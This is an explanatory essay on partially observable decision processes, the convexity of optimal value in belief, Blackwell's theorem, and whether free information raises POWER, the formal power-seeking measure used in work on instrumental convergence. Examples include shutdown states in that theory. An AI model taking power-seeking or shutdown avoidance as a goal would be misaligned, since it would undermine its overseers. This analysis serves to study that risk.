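# Convexity of optimal value in belief, and whether gaining information raises power for every goal

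## Beliefs, optimal value and the formal meaning of power

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do, by its own standards, if it learns something before it acts. A driver benefits from hearing about a closed bridge before choosing a road, and a burglar benefits from finding out which nights a family is away. Their goals are very different, which suggests the general question of whether knowing more is useful whatever one wants.

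Writers on artificial intelligence have tended to say that information raises an agent's power. The usual lists of convergent instrumental goals, which help with a wide range of final goals, include information alongside self-preservation and resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts it among the clear ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its ends. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formally define power in this sense in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Roughly, an agent has more power in states where it could do better on average over many possible goals. But their definition assumes that the agent always sees exactly what state it is in, so it has nothing left to learn about its current state. Studying whether information raises power therefore requires combining the definition with a theory of agents that cannot see everything.

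### Decision processes with hidden states

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in an uncertain world. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s. The process is called "Markov" because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its discounted rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Actions may have uncertain effects, but the agent always knows its current state, as Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) stress in *Planning and acting in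 partially observable stochastic domains*.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that assumption. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) is an early treatment of such problems. The model adds a set of possible observations and an observation channel O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. The state still changes and yields reward as before, but it is hidden, and the agent sees only o. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a large office building that sometimes overshoots its turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same.

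Their model does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. For example, stopping to ask for directions delays a robot's arrival, and a robot that moves forward may learn that it is in a dead end by hitting a wall.

What the robot needs to remember is a belief, a probability for each hidden state. A correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic for the past: once the agent has it, no further detail about earlier actions and observations would help it to earn more. After action a and observation o, the agent passes from its old belief b to a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

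b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, given the old belief. The factor O multiplies this by the probability of the observation in that state, and the denominator makes the results add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares. The third square is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look alike. A step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, while a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. At the start the agent gives probability 1/3 to each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It steps east and does not see the goal. Before it takes that observation into account, the probabilities of the four squares after the step are about 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. The observation rules out square 3, and dividing the other probabilities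 by their total of 0.667 gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After the agent steps east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent now has a fairly good idea that it is in square 4, even though its observations could not distinguish that square from squares 1 and 2.

Since the belief sums up the past, one can treat the belief itself as the state. The outcome is the belief MDP. It has the same actions as the POMDP, and it moves from belief to belief with the probabilities of the observations that produce each new belief. Its reward is the belief-weighted average of the ordinary rewards:

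ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

An agent always knows its own belief, so this new process is fully observed, and an optimal policy for it gives optimal behaviour in the original POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that the reward looks odd, because the agent seems to earn it merely for believing that it is in a good state. They reply that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so its probabilities are the true probabilities of the hidden states, and the reward averaged over them is what the agent should expect. This reply covers only agents with a correct model. An agent with no model cannot compute the update, and *Convex Is Back* (Koutas, Hettegger and colleagues, 2025) points out that it has to work directly from the noisy record of its actions and observations.

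The belief MDP also has many more states than the process it came from. With only two hidden states, there is a belief for every number between 0 and 1. The optimal value is a convex function of the belief, and the argument for free information starts from this convexity.

### Visit vectors, average optimal value and POWER

Turner and colleagues work with a finite, fully observed MDP and let the reward depend on the state alone. A goal is then a list of numbers r, one for each state. Suppose the agent starts in state s and follows some policy. Its visit vector f records the expected discounted time that it spends in each state:

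f = Σₜ γᵗ E[e(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state at time t, and e(s) is the vector with a 1 in the place of s and 0 everywhere else. The entries of f add up to 1/(1−γ). The policy's value is the dot product f · r: multiply the time in each state by the reward there and add up the results. The optimal value of the goal is the largest dot product that any policy can reach,

V*(s) = max f · r, over all f in F(s),

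where F(s) is the attainable set, the collection of all visit vectors that some policy can bring about from s. Everything about the world sits in F(s) and everything about the agent's wishes sits in r. One can therefore hold the world fixed and let the goal vary.

Turner and colleagues base their definition of power on the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They choose a probability distribution over goals and compute the average optimal value, which is the expectation of V*(s) when the goal is drawn at random from that distribution.

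Their example has a shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, and a room with two states, where the agent can stay in either state as long as it likes. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The expected value of one draw is 1/2, and the expected value of the larger of two is 2/3. The average optimal value from the shutdown state is therefore (1/2)/(1−γ). From a state in the room it is 1/2 + (2/3)γ/(1−γ), because the agent first collects the reward of its current state and then spends the rest of time in the better of the two. These values are 5 and 6.5 at γ = 0.9, and 50 and 66.5 at γ = 0.99.

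These figures show the two defects that led Turner and colleagues to correct the measure. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it already occupies, over which it has no control. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so that the numbers reflect the agent's patience as much as its options. They subtract the present reward and rescale what is left:

POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

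Excluding the present step, the discounted visits add up to γ/(1−γ), and multiplying them by the factor in front gives weights that add up to one. POWER is thus an average reward per future step, on the same scale as the rewards themselves. In the example it is 1/2 for the shutdown state and 2/3 for the room, at every discount rate. The same environment has another room with two states. The agent can stay in the first, but from the second it must return to the first at once. The POWER of the first state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises, because an agent that prefers the second state can be there only every other step.

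The correction matters little for questions about information. An observation is free information if it does not change the world, the rewards or the time available. Free information leaves the expected present reward unchanged, so any increase it brings in average optimal value is also an increase in POWER, up to the constant factor.

### What "most goals" means

POWER depends on the distribution over goals. Under a perverse distribution that puts all its probability on a goal rewarding only shutdown, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by permuting goals. The orbit of a goal is the set of goals produced by reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. "A is at least as good as B" holds for most goals if, in each orbit, at least as many goals strictly favour A as strictly favour B. They compare this test to a vote, and they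 also apply it to whole distributions over goals, with a single goal as a special case.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent in the two-room environment that assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states on the left, 1 to each of two states on the right and 0 to the rest. This agent will shut itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s gives a goal in the same orbit that makes the agent go right, and swapping it with one of the 2s gives another that makes it go left.

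The main theorems rely on pairing goals in this way. Suppose the attainable set from one state contains a relabelled copy of the attainable set from another, where the relabelling swaps states in pairs. Then the swap turns each goal that does better from the state with the smaller set into a goal that does better from the state with the larger set. Goals that do better from the state with the smaller set therefore never outnumber those that do better from the other state.

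A vote of this kind counts goals without considering how likely an agent is to have each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit are more likely than others, because designers try to specify good reward functions. Thorstad objects more strongly that an agent maximises its own values, not permutations of them, so a count over permutations is little help in predicting what that agent will do. His objection applies to predictions of behaviour, and the count still describes how useful a position is across goals.

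Counting goals and averaging over them can also give opposite results. Turner and colleagues construct an environment with independent uniform rewards in which, at a discount rate of 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The action leading to the state with less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3, and the other with probability 1/3. The results differ because averaging takes into account how much each goal gains, which counting ignores. "Information raises POWER" and "most goals favour getting the information" are therefore separate claims that need separate arguments.

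All of these results concern optimal policies in finite MDPs that the agent observes fully. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partially observable. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but leave that case to future work. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees, in which a goal is any utility function over final outcomes. The attainable set there is the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that some strategy can bring about.

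### A small example

One example, small enough to work out by hand, will serve throughout. There are two equally likely hidden states, s₁ and s₂, such as rain and no rain in the hills. The agent chooses once between two actions, A and B, such as taking the hill road or the valley road. A goal consists of four rewards, one for each combination of state and action, and each reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

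These rewards attach to pairs of a state and an action, whereas Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states. The difference doesn't matter, because we can make each pair lead to its own final state, where the agent stays, and give that state the pair's reward. This produces four final states with four rewards, so the goal is again a reward function over states.

Write b for the agent's probability of s₁. The best it can expect from its choice is the larger of two numbers:

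b·r(s₁, A) + (1−b)·r(s₂, A)  and  b·r(s₁, B) + (1−b)·r(s₂, B)

Suppose a goal gives action A a reward of 0.9 in s₁ and 0.1 in s₂, and action B a reward of 0.2 in s₁ and 0.6 in s₂. At b = 1/2, A has expected reward 0.5 and B has 0.4, so the agent picks A. Once the present step is removed from the visit vectors and the rest is rescaled, A's vector puts weight 1/2 on each of its two final states, and B's puts weight 1/2 on each of the other two. The agent cannot put all its weight on the final state worth 0.9, because it does not know which hidden state it is in.

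At b = 1/2, each action's expected reward is the mean of two uniform draws, which averages 1/2 over goals. The expected gap between the two actions is 7/30. The better action is half that gap above the average, so the agent can expect 1/2 + 7/60 = 37/60, about 0.617. Because the final states last forever and the definition removes the present reward, 37/60 is also the POWER of this belief, if we extend the definition from states to beliefs. An agent with no choice of action would have a POWER of 1/2.

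If the four rewards are all different, the orbit contains 24 goals. Swapping the rewards of A and B within each hidden state pairs every goal that favours A with one that favours B, so without observations, equally many goals favour each action. Any advantage that appears once the agent can observe something must therefore come from the observation.

### Three meanings of "more informed"

Whether being more informed makes an agent more powerful depends on which of at least three meanings we give the phrase.

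In everyday speech, a well-informed agent is often just a confident one, whose belief is less spread out over the hidden states. A standard measure of this spread is entropy, which is highest when all states are equally likely and zero when one state is certain. Kaelbling and colleagues use this meaning to explain the shape of the optimal value function. They argue that an agent near a corner of the belief space can choose its actions more appropriately than one in the middle, and so tends to earn more. They also describe the value of information as the difference in value between a high-entropy and a low-entropy belief. This conflates having a low-entropy belief with getting an observation. An agent cannot simply choose a low-entropy belief, because it can only get observations whose results it doesn't know beforehand.

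Another meaning therefore concerns all the beliefs that an observation may produce, with their probabilities. In the tiger problem, a standard test case that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, a tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An agent that listens hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85. Before listening, the agent gives probability 0.5 to the tiger being behind the left door. Afterwards, it will give either 0.85 or 0.15, each equally likely. The possible beliefs average out to the original one, as they must for any agent that follows Bayes' rule. A more informative signal spreads them more widely around the same average, a standard result that *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) sets out for two hidden states.

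An informative observation can still leave the agent less certain than before. Suppose the agent has heard the tiger on the left once and listens again. With probability 0.745 it hears the tiger on the left again, and its belief that the tiger is there rises from 0.85 to about 0.97. With probability 0.255 it hears the tiger on the right, and its belief falls back to 0.5, where it was before the agent first listened. The average of the two possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.85, as it should be, because the expected belief after an observation equals the belief before it.

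The phrase can also refer to the observation channel, apart from any particular belief. One channel is a garbling of another if it can be obtained from the other by adding noise that does not depend on the hidden state. Hearing with accuracy 0.65 is a garbling of hearing with accuracy 0.85, because reversing the more accurate result with probability 2/7 produces the less accurate one. In the discounted, endless version of the tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues found that an agent with the better hearing opens a door once it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, while an agent with the worse hearing needs a margin of five. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares a shopper who reads raw reviews, and so knows who wrote them, with one who sees only the ratings. Deleting the names is a way of adding noise,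 so the ratings alone are a garbling of the reviews.

Immorlica and colleagues restate the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that channel A is a garbling of channel B exactly when B scatters the resulting beliefs at least as widely around the same average, and exactly when every decision-maker can do at least as well with B as with A. The theorem ranks ways of observing before the result is known, and does not rank a confident belief above an uncertain one. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, likewise distinguish measures of the uncertainty in a belief from measures of the information in an observation, and give formulas for deriving either kind of measure from its counterpart.

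## The case that free information never hurts any goal

Blackwell's theorem covers every decision-maker at once. It rests on a simpler fact about one agent with one goal: the agent's optimal value V is a convex function of its belief. This means that for any two beliefs b₁ and b₂, and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

V(λb₁ + (1−λ)b₂) ≤ λV(b₁) + (1−λ)V(b₂)

With two hidden states, the belief is a number between 0 and 1 and V is a curve. Convexity means that the line segment joining any two points on the curve never passes below it. The inequality can be read as a claim about information, because the left side is the value of acting on a mixture of two beliefs and the right side is the average value of acting after finding out which of the two to hold.

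### Why optimal value is convex

Under the goal in the two-roads example, action A earns a reward of 0.9 in s₁ and 0.1 in s₂, while action B earns 0.2 and 0.6. If b is the probability of s₁, the expected rewards are straight lines in b, 0.1 + 0.8b for A and 0.6 − 0.4b for B. The agent chooses whichever action has the higher expected reward, so V follows B's line down to a single kink at b = 5/12, then A's line upwards.

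The same result holds for any number of actions. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves this in two lines, using the facts that the expected payoff of a fixed action is linear in the belief and that the maximum of linear functions is convex. At the mixed belief, the best action's value equals the weighted average of that action's values at b₁ and b₂, and at each of those beliefs the agent can do at least as well by choosing again.

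When there are many steps, the agent's later actions depend on what it observes. A conditional plan specifies a first action and, for each observation that might follow, a plan for the remaining steps. In the usual version of the tiger problem, the reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. With two steps and no discounting, one plan is to listen, then open the right-hand door if the tiger sounds as if it is on the left, and otherwise listen again. The agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. The plan is therefore worth −1 + 0.85·10 − 0.15·1 = 7.35 if the tiger is on the left, and −1 − 0.15·100 − 0.85·1 = −16.85 if it is on the right. An agent that assigns probability b to the tiger being on the left expects 7.35b − 16.85(1−b), which is another straight line in b. This is −4.75 at b = 0.5 and 3.72 at b = 0.85.

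The line is straight because the plan reacts to observations and never to the belief itself. The belief only supplies the weights on the hidden states. The list of a plan's values, one for each hidden state, is its alpha vector. If the plan starts with action a and continues after observation o with a plan whose alpha vector is αₒ, then

α(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Σₒ O(s′, a, o) αₒ(s′)

and the plan's value at belief b is Σₛ b(s) α(s). An agent that works out its best action afresh at every step still ends up doing something definite after each sequence of observations, so from any given starting belief its behaviour amounts to one of these plans. The optimal value is therefore the largest of finitely many linear functions, which makes it convex and piecewise linear.

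Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, reaches the same result by working backwards from the last step. The value of continuing after an observation depends on the updated belief, which Bayes' rule computes by dividing by the probability of the observation. The agent weights that value by the same probability, so the two cancel, leaving a maximum of functions linear in the old belief for each observation. Adding these up over observations and taking the best action preserves convexity and piecewise linearity.

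The number of plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. With three actions and two possible observations, as in the tiger problem, there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Many of them are not the best at any belief, and Krishnamurthy describes a linear-programming test for finding and discarding these, although in the worst case there are none to discard.

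Researchers established these facts over about a decade. Åström followed his 1965 paper with a four-page sequel, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information II* (1969), whose subtitle gives its subject as the convexity of the loss function. Smallwood and Sondik showed in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) that the optimal payoff is piecewise linear and convex when a finite number of decisions remain. They used this result to compute optimal policies, with machine maintenance as their example.

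For an endless problem, value iteration starts from a value of zero everywhere and repeatedly adds one more step. After N steps, the remaining rewards are worth at most γᴺ/(1−γ) times the largest reward, whatever the belief. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is less than 0.0003 after 100 steps. The finite-horizon values therefore converge to the optimal value uniformly across beliefs. Each of them satisfies the convexity inequality, so their limit does too.

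The number of straight pieces can keep growing, so the limit may be a smooth curve rather than a piecewise linear one, much as polygons with more and more sides approach a circle. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (Sondik, 1978) identifies a class of "finitely transient" policies whose cost functions remain piecewise linear, and uses them to approximate the others.

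Convexity doesn't require discounting. In *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020) study the highest probability with which any policy ever reaches a bad state, with no discounting and no time limit. No algorithm can decide in general whether this probability exceeds a given threshold. They nevertheless prove that the probability is convex in the belief, because weighted sums with non-negative weights, maxima and limits all preserve convexity.

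Some of these papers describe the value function as concave because they minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. Reversing the sign of every cost turns one description into the other, so "information never raises optimal cost" is equivalent to "information never lowers optimal value". According to *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, a set of lecture notes on comparing experiments, the preference for losses is historical and does not affect the results.

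The optimal value is convex in belief, but the estimate an agent learns by trial and error may not be. Koutas and colleagues trained neural networks on the tiger problem with perfect hearing and found that most of the value functions they plotted from standard training were not convex. They tried restricting the network's weights so that its output had to be convex and, separately, adding a penalty to the training loss wherever the estimate violated convexity. Among agents that had found the optimal policy with perfect hearing, those trained for convexity generally did better when the hearing was made unreliable. The agents had only encountered beliefs of 0, 0.5 and 1 in training, so they had to extrapolate to everything in between. On a harder problem, in which a robot judges rocks from a distance, a penalty based on the slope of the value function matched or beat standard training in every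 setting. Restricting the weights was much less successful, and only 68 of 200 tiger runs found the optimal policy that way, compared with 193 under standard training.

### From convexity to the value of an observation

Suppose the agent is about to receive a free observation. Observation o has probability Pr(o) and would change its belief from b to bₒ. The possible new beliefs average out to the old one, so Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity from two points to any number, gives

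Σₒ Pr(o) V(bₒ) ≥ V(Σₒ Pr(o) bₒ) = V(b)

The left side is the reward the agent can expect if it observes before acting, and the right side is what it can expect if it doesn't. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) defines the value of information as the difference between the two. The argument holds whichever rewards the agent cares about.

In the two-road example, the goal above has value 0.5 at b = 1/2. A forecast that is right with probability 0.85 moves the agent's belief to 0.85 or 0.15, where its best action is worth 0.78 or 0.54, respectively. These values average 0.66, so the forecast is worth 0.16. A perfect forecast gives a value of 0.9 or 0.6, with an average of 0.75.

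The guarantee concerns the expected value before the agent looks, so a particular result can still be bad news. If the agent starts with b = 0.9, taking action A is worth 0.82. If it then learns that the state is s₂, it switches to B and expects only 0.6. It is still better off than if it had not looked, because A would have yielded 0.1 in s₂. The 0.82 was an average over both states, and s₁ has now been ruled out. Averaged over both possible results, looking is worth 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.6 = 0.87.

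Convexity also limits how much information can help. The value of a belief is at most the average value of being certain of each hidden state, weighted by the belief's probabilities. That average is at most the average value to an agent that sees the state at every step. Bork and colleagues use these two bounds to cut short their search through the belief MDP, since the fully observed values are far easier to compute and give an upper bound for every belief.

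A second proof does not use convexity. An agent that receives an observation can ignore it and do whatever it would have done otherwise. Every plan open to the uninformed agent is therefore open to the informed one, with the same expected reward, so the informed agent's best plan is at least as good. In terms of visit vectors, free information never removes a vector from the attainable set, so it cannot lower the maximum of f · r for any r.

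This proof makes the assumptions easier to see. The agent must be able to ignore the observation, and making it must not change anything else, so it must be free and must not cause anyone else to react. The first proof better shows when information is valuable, which is when V bends between the beliefs the information may lead to.

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, compares the optimal agent over many steps with an agent that plans as though it will never observe anything again. The second agent predicts its future beliefs from the transition probabilities alone. The optimal agent's value is at least as high at every belief and for every first action. Wei credits the single-decision version of this result to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on information value. Wei also bounds the one-step advantage of planning with observations by a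 constant times the square root of the expected information gain, which measures how far the observation moves the belief on average. The constant depends only on the discount rate and the size of the largest reward, so an observation that hardly moves the belief is worth little to any goal whose rewards are of moderate size.

Philosophers usually attribute the result to the statistician I. J. Good, who published *On the Principle of Total Evidence* in 1967. Good wanted to explain why a rational person who already has probabilities to act on should collect free evidence. He argued that looking at the evidence first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing immediately, and a higher one if the evidence might change the choice. The person forms both expectations before looking, on the assumption that they will update by Bayes' rule and then choose what is best by their new probabilities.

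### Blackwell's theorem

So far the alternative to an observation has been no observation. Blackwell's theorem compares two observation channels. Let P(o|s) and Q(o|s) be the probabilities of observation o in hidden state s under each. These three conditions are equivalent:

- Q is a garbling of P: for some set of noise probabilities M(o′|o), Q(o′|s) = Σₒ P(o|s) M(o′|o).
- For every starting belief and every convex function φ, the expected value of φ at the new belief is at least as high under P as under Q.
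- In every decision problem, the agent's expected optimal value is at least as high under P as under Q.

The garbling condition implies the condition on convex functions, again by Jensen's inequality. When noise turns several observations into the same o′, the belief after o′ is a weighted average of the beliefs that the original observations would have produced. Applying a convex function to this average belief never gives more than taking the same weighted average of the function's values at the original beliefs. The condition on decision problems then follows because the optimal value is a convex function of the belief.

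Getting back from decision problems to garbling is harder, and it requires the separating-hyperplane theorem: if a point lies outside a closed convex set, some flat surface has the point on one side and the set on the other. Suppose Q is not a garbling of P. The garblings of P that use the same observation labels as Q form a closed convex set of tables, with a row for each hidden state and a column for each observation, and Q lies outside this set. There must then be numbers W(s, o) such that

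Σ W(s, o) Q(o|s) > Σ W(s, o) G(o|s)

for every garbling G of P, where the sums run over all states and observations.

These numbers define a decision problem. The agent has one action for each observation that Q can produce, and the reward for action o in state s is W(s, o) divided by the starting probability of s. An agent with channel Q can take the action that matches its observation, which makes its expected reward equal to the left side. An agent with channel P must choose its actions from its observations by some rule, possibly a random one. Any such rule has the same form as M, so this agent's expected reward equals the right side for some garbling G. The agent with Q does better, so P is not at least as good as Q in every decision problem. Therefore, whenever one channel is not a garbling of another, the first gives a higher expected reward than the second for some goal, whose rewards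 come from the separating surface.

Several people helped establish the equivalence. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, offered one method of comparing channels, and Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman had introduced another. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with showing that the two methods agree when the number of possible observations is finite, and extends the result to infinitely many. He also considers weaker comparisons that use only decision problems with a fixed number of actions. With two hidden states, these are as strong as the full comparison. The two-road example has two hidden states and two actions, so its goals are varied enough to reveal any difference between two forecasts.

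The theorem also covers an agent that wants only accurate beliefs. One can grade its probabilities with a proper scoring rule, under which the agent always gets the best expected score by reporting its real probabilities. Such rules correspond to convex functions of the belief. Pruss (2025) points out that one experiment is therefore at least as good as another by every proper scoring rule exactly when the condition on convex functions holds.

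The theorem extends to agents that act repeatedly. At each step, an agent with the better channel can add the noise to its own observations, and so follow any policy available to an agent with the worse channel. Replacing a POMDP's channel with a better one at every step therefore never lowers the optimal value of any goal, provided the transitions and rewards stay the same.

Krishnamurthy (2017), in *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing*, applies the theorem to an agent that must choose a sensor at each step. The choice affects what the agent sees but not how the hidden state moves. If the more accurate sensor Blackwell-dominates the other, meaning that the other is a garbling of it, then by Jensen's inequality its expected future cost is no higher. Whenever it also has the lower immediate cost at the current belief, using it is optimal, however long the problem lasts. In those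 cases the agent can choose by comparing immediate costs, which usually takes far less computation than solving the whole POMDP. One example is the choice between measuring the state and only predicting it, where prediction is equivalent to a completely uninformative sensor, which every sensor dominates. Rieder and Zagst (1994), in *Monotonicity and Bounds for Convex Stochastic Control Models*, had earlier used Blackwell's ordering to compare value functions in partially observed control problems.

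For many pairs of channels, neither is a garbling of the other, so the theorem does not rank them. But every channel is at least as good as seeing nothing.

### From one goal to the average over goals

The optimal value of every goal is convex in the belief, so the average optimal value over goals is convex too. An inequality that holds for each goal still holds after multiplying by probabilities and summing. Free information therefore cannot lower the average optimal value in expectation.

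POWER is also convex in the belief. Its definition subtracts the expected present reward, which is linear in the belief, and subtracting a linear function from a convex one leaves it convex, as does multiplying by a positive constant. Jensen's inequality therefore applies to POWER directly.

This conclusion holds for every distribution over goals for which the averages are finite. The results of Turner and colleagues about which states have more POWER are less robust, because a distribution concentrated on shutdown can reverse them. Even under that distribution, free information can't lower POWER. Within each orbit, having the information may be strictly better for some goals and is strictly worse for none.

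The result is also weak because "never lowers" allows for no effect at all. Learning tomorrow's weather on a distant planet satisfies the inequality for every human goal, but presumably with equality for nearly all of them. For information to raise power, it must strictly increase the optimal value for some goals.

### When a goal gains strictly

De Lara and Gossner show that, for a single decision, information has no value if and only if some action that is optimal beforehand remains optimal after every observation that has positive probability. Suppose an action is optimal at the starting belief. Its expected reward is linear in the belief, so the average of that reward over the possible new beliefs equals its expected reward at the starting belief. The agent's optimal value is at least as high as this action's expected reward at each new belief, so the two averages can be equal only if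 the action remains optimal at all of them.

With many steps, the same argument applies to plans. A goal gains strictly when no single continuation plan is optimal at every belief the observation may produce. Because a plan may respond to later observations, an early look at something the agent will see later anyway has no value if it can't affect any action before then. According to Nyarko (1994), *On the Convexity of the Value Function in Bayesian Optimal Control Problems*, the value function is strictly convex, and the inequality in Blackwell's theorem is strict, if and only if different starting beliefs may lead to different optimal actions.

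An example from De Lara and Gossner shows how a relevant observation can be worthless. There are two states and three serious options. The first option pays 3 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, the second pays 2 in both, and the third pays nothing in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2. If p is the probability of state 2, the first option is best up to p = 1/3, the safe second option is best from 1/3 to 4/5, and the third is best above that. Suppose the agent starts at p = 1/2. A signal with accuracy 0.65 moves p to 0.35 or 0.65, where the safe option is still best, so the signal is worth nothing. A signal with accuracy 0.85 moves p to 0.15 or 0.85, where the best options have expected payoffs of 2.55 and 2.125. These average about 2.34, which is 0.34 more than the safe option pays.

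At p = 1/3, however, the agent is undecided because the first two options are equally good, and even a tiny amount of information breaks the tie. A signal that moves the belief up or down by 0.01, with equal probability, is worth 0.015. De Lara and Gossner show that the value of such tie-breaking information is roughly proportional to the distance it moves the belief. If the optimal action instead changes smoothly with the belief, the value grows roughly with the square of that distance.

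### How many goals gain, and how much

In the two-road example with its four random rewards, the uninformed agent has an average optimal value of 37/60 at b = 1/2. An agent that learns the hidden state before choosing gets the larger of two uniform rewards in either state, which averages 2/3. Full information therefore raises the average, and with it POWER, by 2/3 − 37/60 = 1/20.

Only half of the goals contribute to this gain. The agent gains from learning the state if different actions are best in the two states, and otherwise gains nothing. The two cases are equally common because swapping the two rewards in s₂ turns a goal of one kind into a goal of the other. In an orbit of 24 goals with four different rewards, the agent gains under 12 of them, by 1/10 on average, and gains nothing under the other 12.

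One can also work out the average for other beliefs. Integrating over the four uniform rewards gives, for b of at least 1/2,

average optimal value = 1/2 + b/6 + (1−b)²/(12b) − (1−b)³/(60b²)

The curve is symmetric, with the same value at b and 1−b. Each goal's value function consists of one or two straight pieces, but the kinks fall at different beliefs for different goals, so averaging over goals smooths them out and makes the curve strictly convex. In this example, every forecast that moves the belief therefore strictly raises POWER, even though it adds no value for many goals.

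The table compares forecasts of different accuracy, starting from b = 1/2. The example goal has rewards 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6.

| Accuracy of forecast | Value for the example goal | Average optimal value | Share of goals that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 0.50 | 0.617 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.622 | 19% |
| 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.644 | 39% |
| 1 (full information) | 0.75 | 0.667 | 50% |

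Weak information adds very little on average. A forecast with accuracy 0.55 raises the average by less than 0.001, because few goals are close enough to a tie for it to matter, and those few gain only slightly. Moving from accuracy 0.55 to 0.65 triples the shift in belief and increases the average gain about ninefold, which resembles the smooth case that De Lara and Gossner describe.

The share of unaffected goals shrinks rapidly in larger problems. Suppose there are n hidden states, all of them possible, and m actions, with an independent reward from the same continuous distribution for each combination. Full information is useless to a goal only if one action is best in every state. The chance that a given action is best in all n states is (1/m)ⁿ, and there are m actions, so the share of goals that gain nothing is

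m · (1/m)ⁿ = m^(1−n)

The probability that the same action is best in every state, so that information adds nothing, is 1/2 for two states and two actions, and 1/512 for ten states and two actions. The average gain from information also grows with the number of states. With ten equally likely states, two actions and uniform rewards, an uninformed agent averages about 0.55 and an informed one averages 2/3. As the number of states increases, each action's expected reward without information approaches 1/2, so the average gain approaches 1/6.

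These shares depend heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent. In most real problems, the features that make an action good in one state also make it good in others. For example, a traveller who hates steep roads will take the valley road in any weather. If such goals are common, the share that gains nothing from free information can remain large however many hidden states there are, although no goal will lose from it.

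## The case that goals agree on little about which information is better

An agent with limited time or memory usually has to choose between observations, and goals usually don't all favor the same one. By Blackwell's theorem, all goals agree on which of two channels is better only when one is a garbling of the other. Most pairs of channels are not related in this way, so which is better depends on the goal.

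### Bits are not a common currency

Suppose there are four equally likely hidden states, numbered 1 to 4. A single-state test tells the agent whether the state is 1. A pair test tells it whether the state is one of 1 and 2, or one of 3 and 4. The usual measure of how much a test reveals is the expected fall in entropy, in bits. The pair test always leaves two equally likely states, which reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1. The single-state test settles everything with probability 1/4 and otherwise leaves three equally likely states, so it carries

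(1/4)·log₂ 4 + (3/4)·log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.81 bits

Suppose the agent earns 1 for saying correctly whether the state is 1, and 0 otherwise. With no test, it says "no" and is right with probability 3/4. With the single-state test, it is always right. With the pair test, it is certain after hearing "3 or 4" but can only guess after hearing "1 or 2", so it is still right with probability 3/4. The pair test carries a full bit but adds nothing to this agent's expected reward, while the single-state test carries 0.81 bits and adds 1/4. If the agent instead earns 1 for naming the right pair, the pair test raises its probability of being right from 1/2 to 1, and the single-state test raises it only to 3/4.

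Garbling a channel never increases the expected fall in entropy, so a channel that carries fewer bits than another cannot be at least as good for every goal. But a channel that carries more bits can still be worse for some goals, because the expected fall in entropy is a channel's value to one agent, whose score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state. Ranking channels by bits amounts to adopting that agent's goal.

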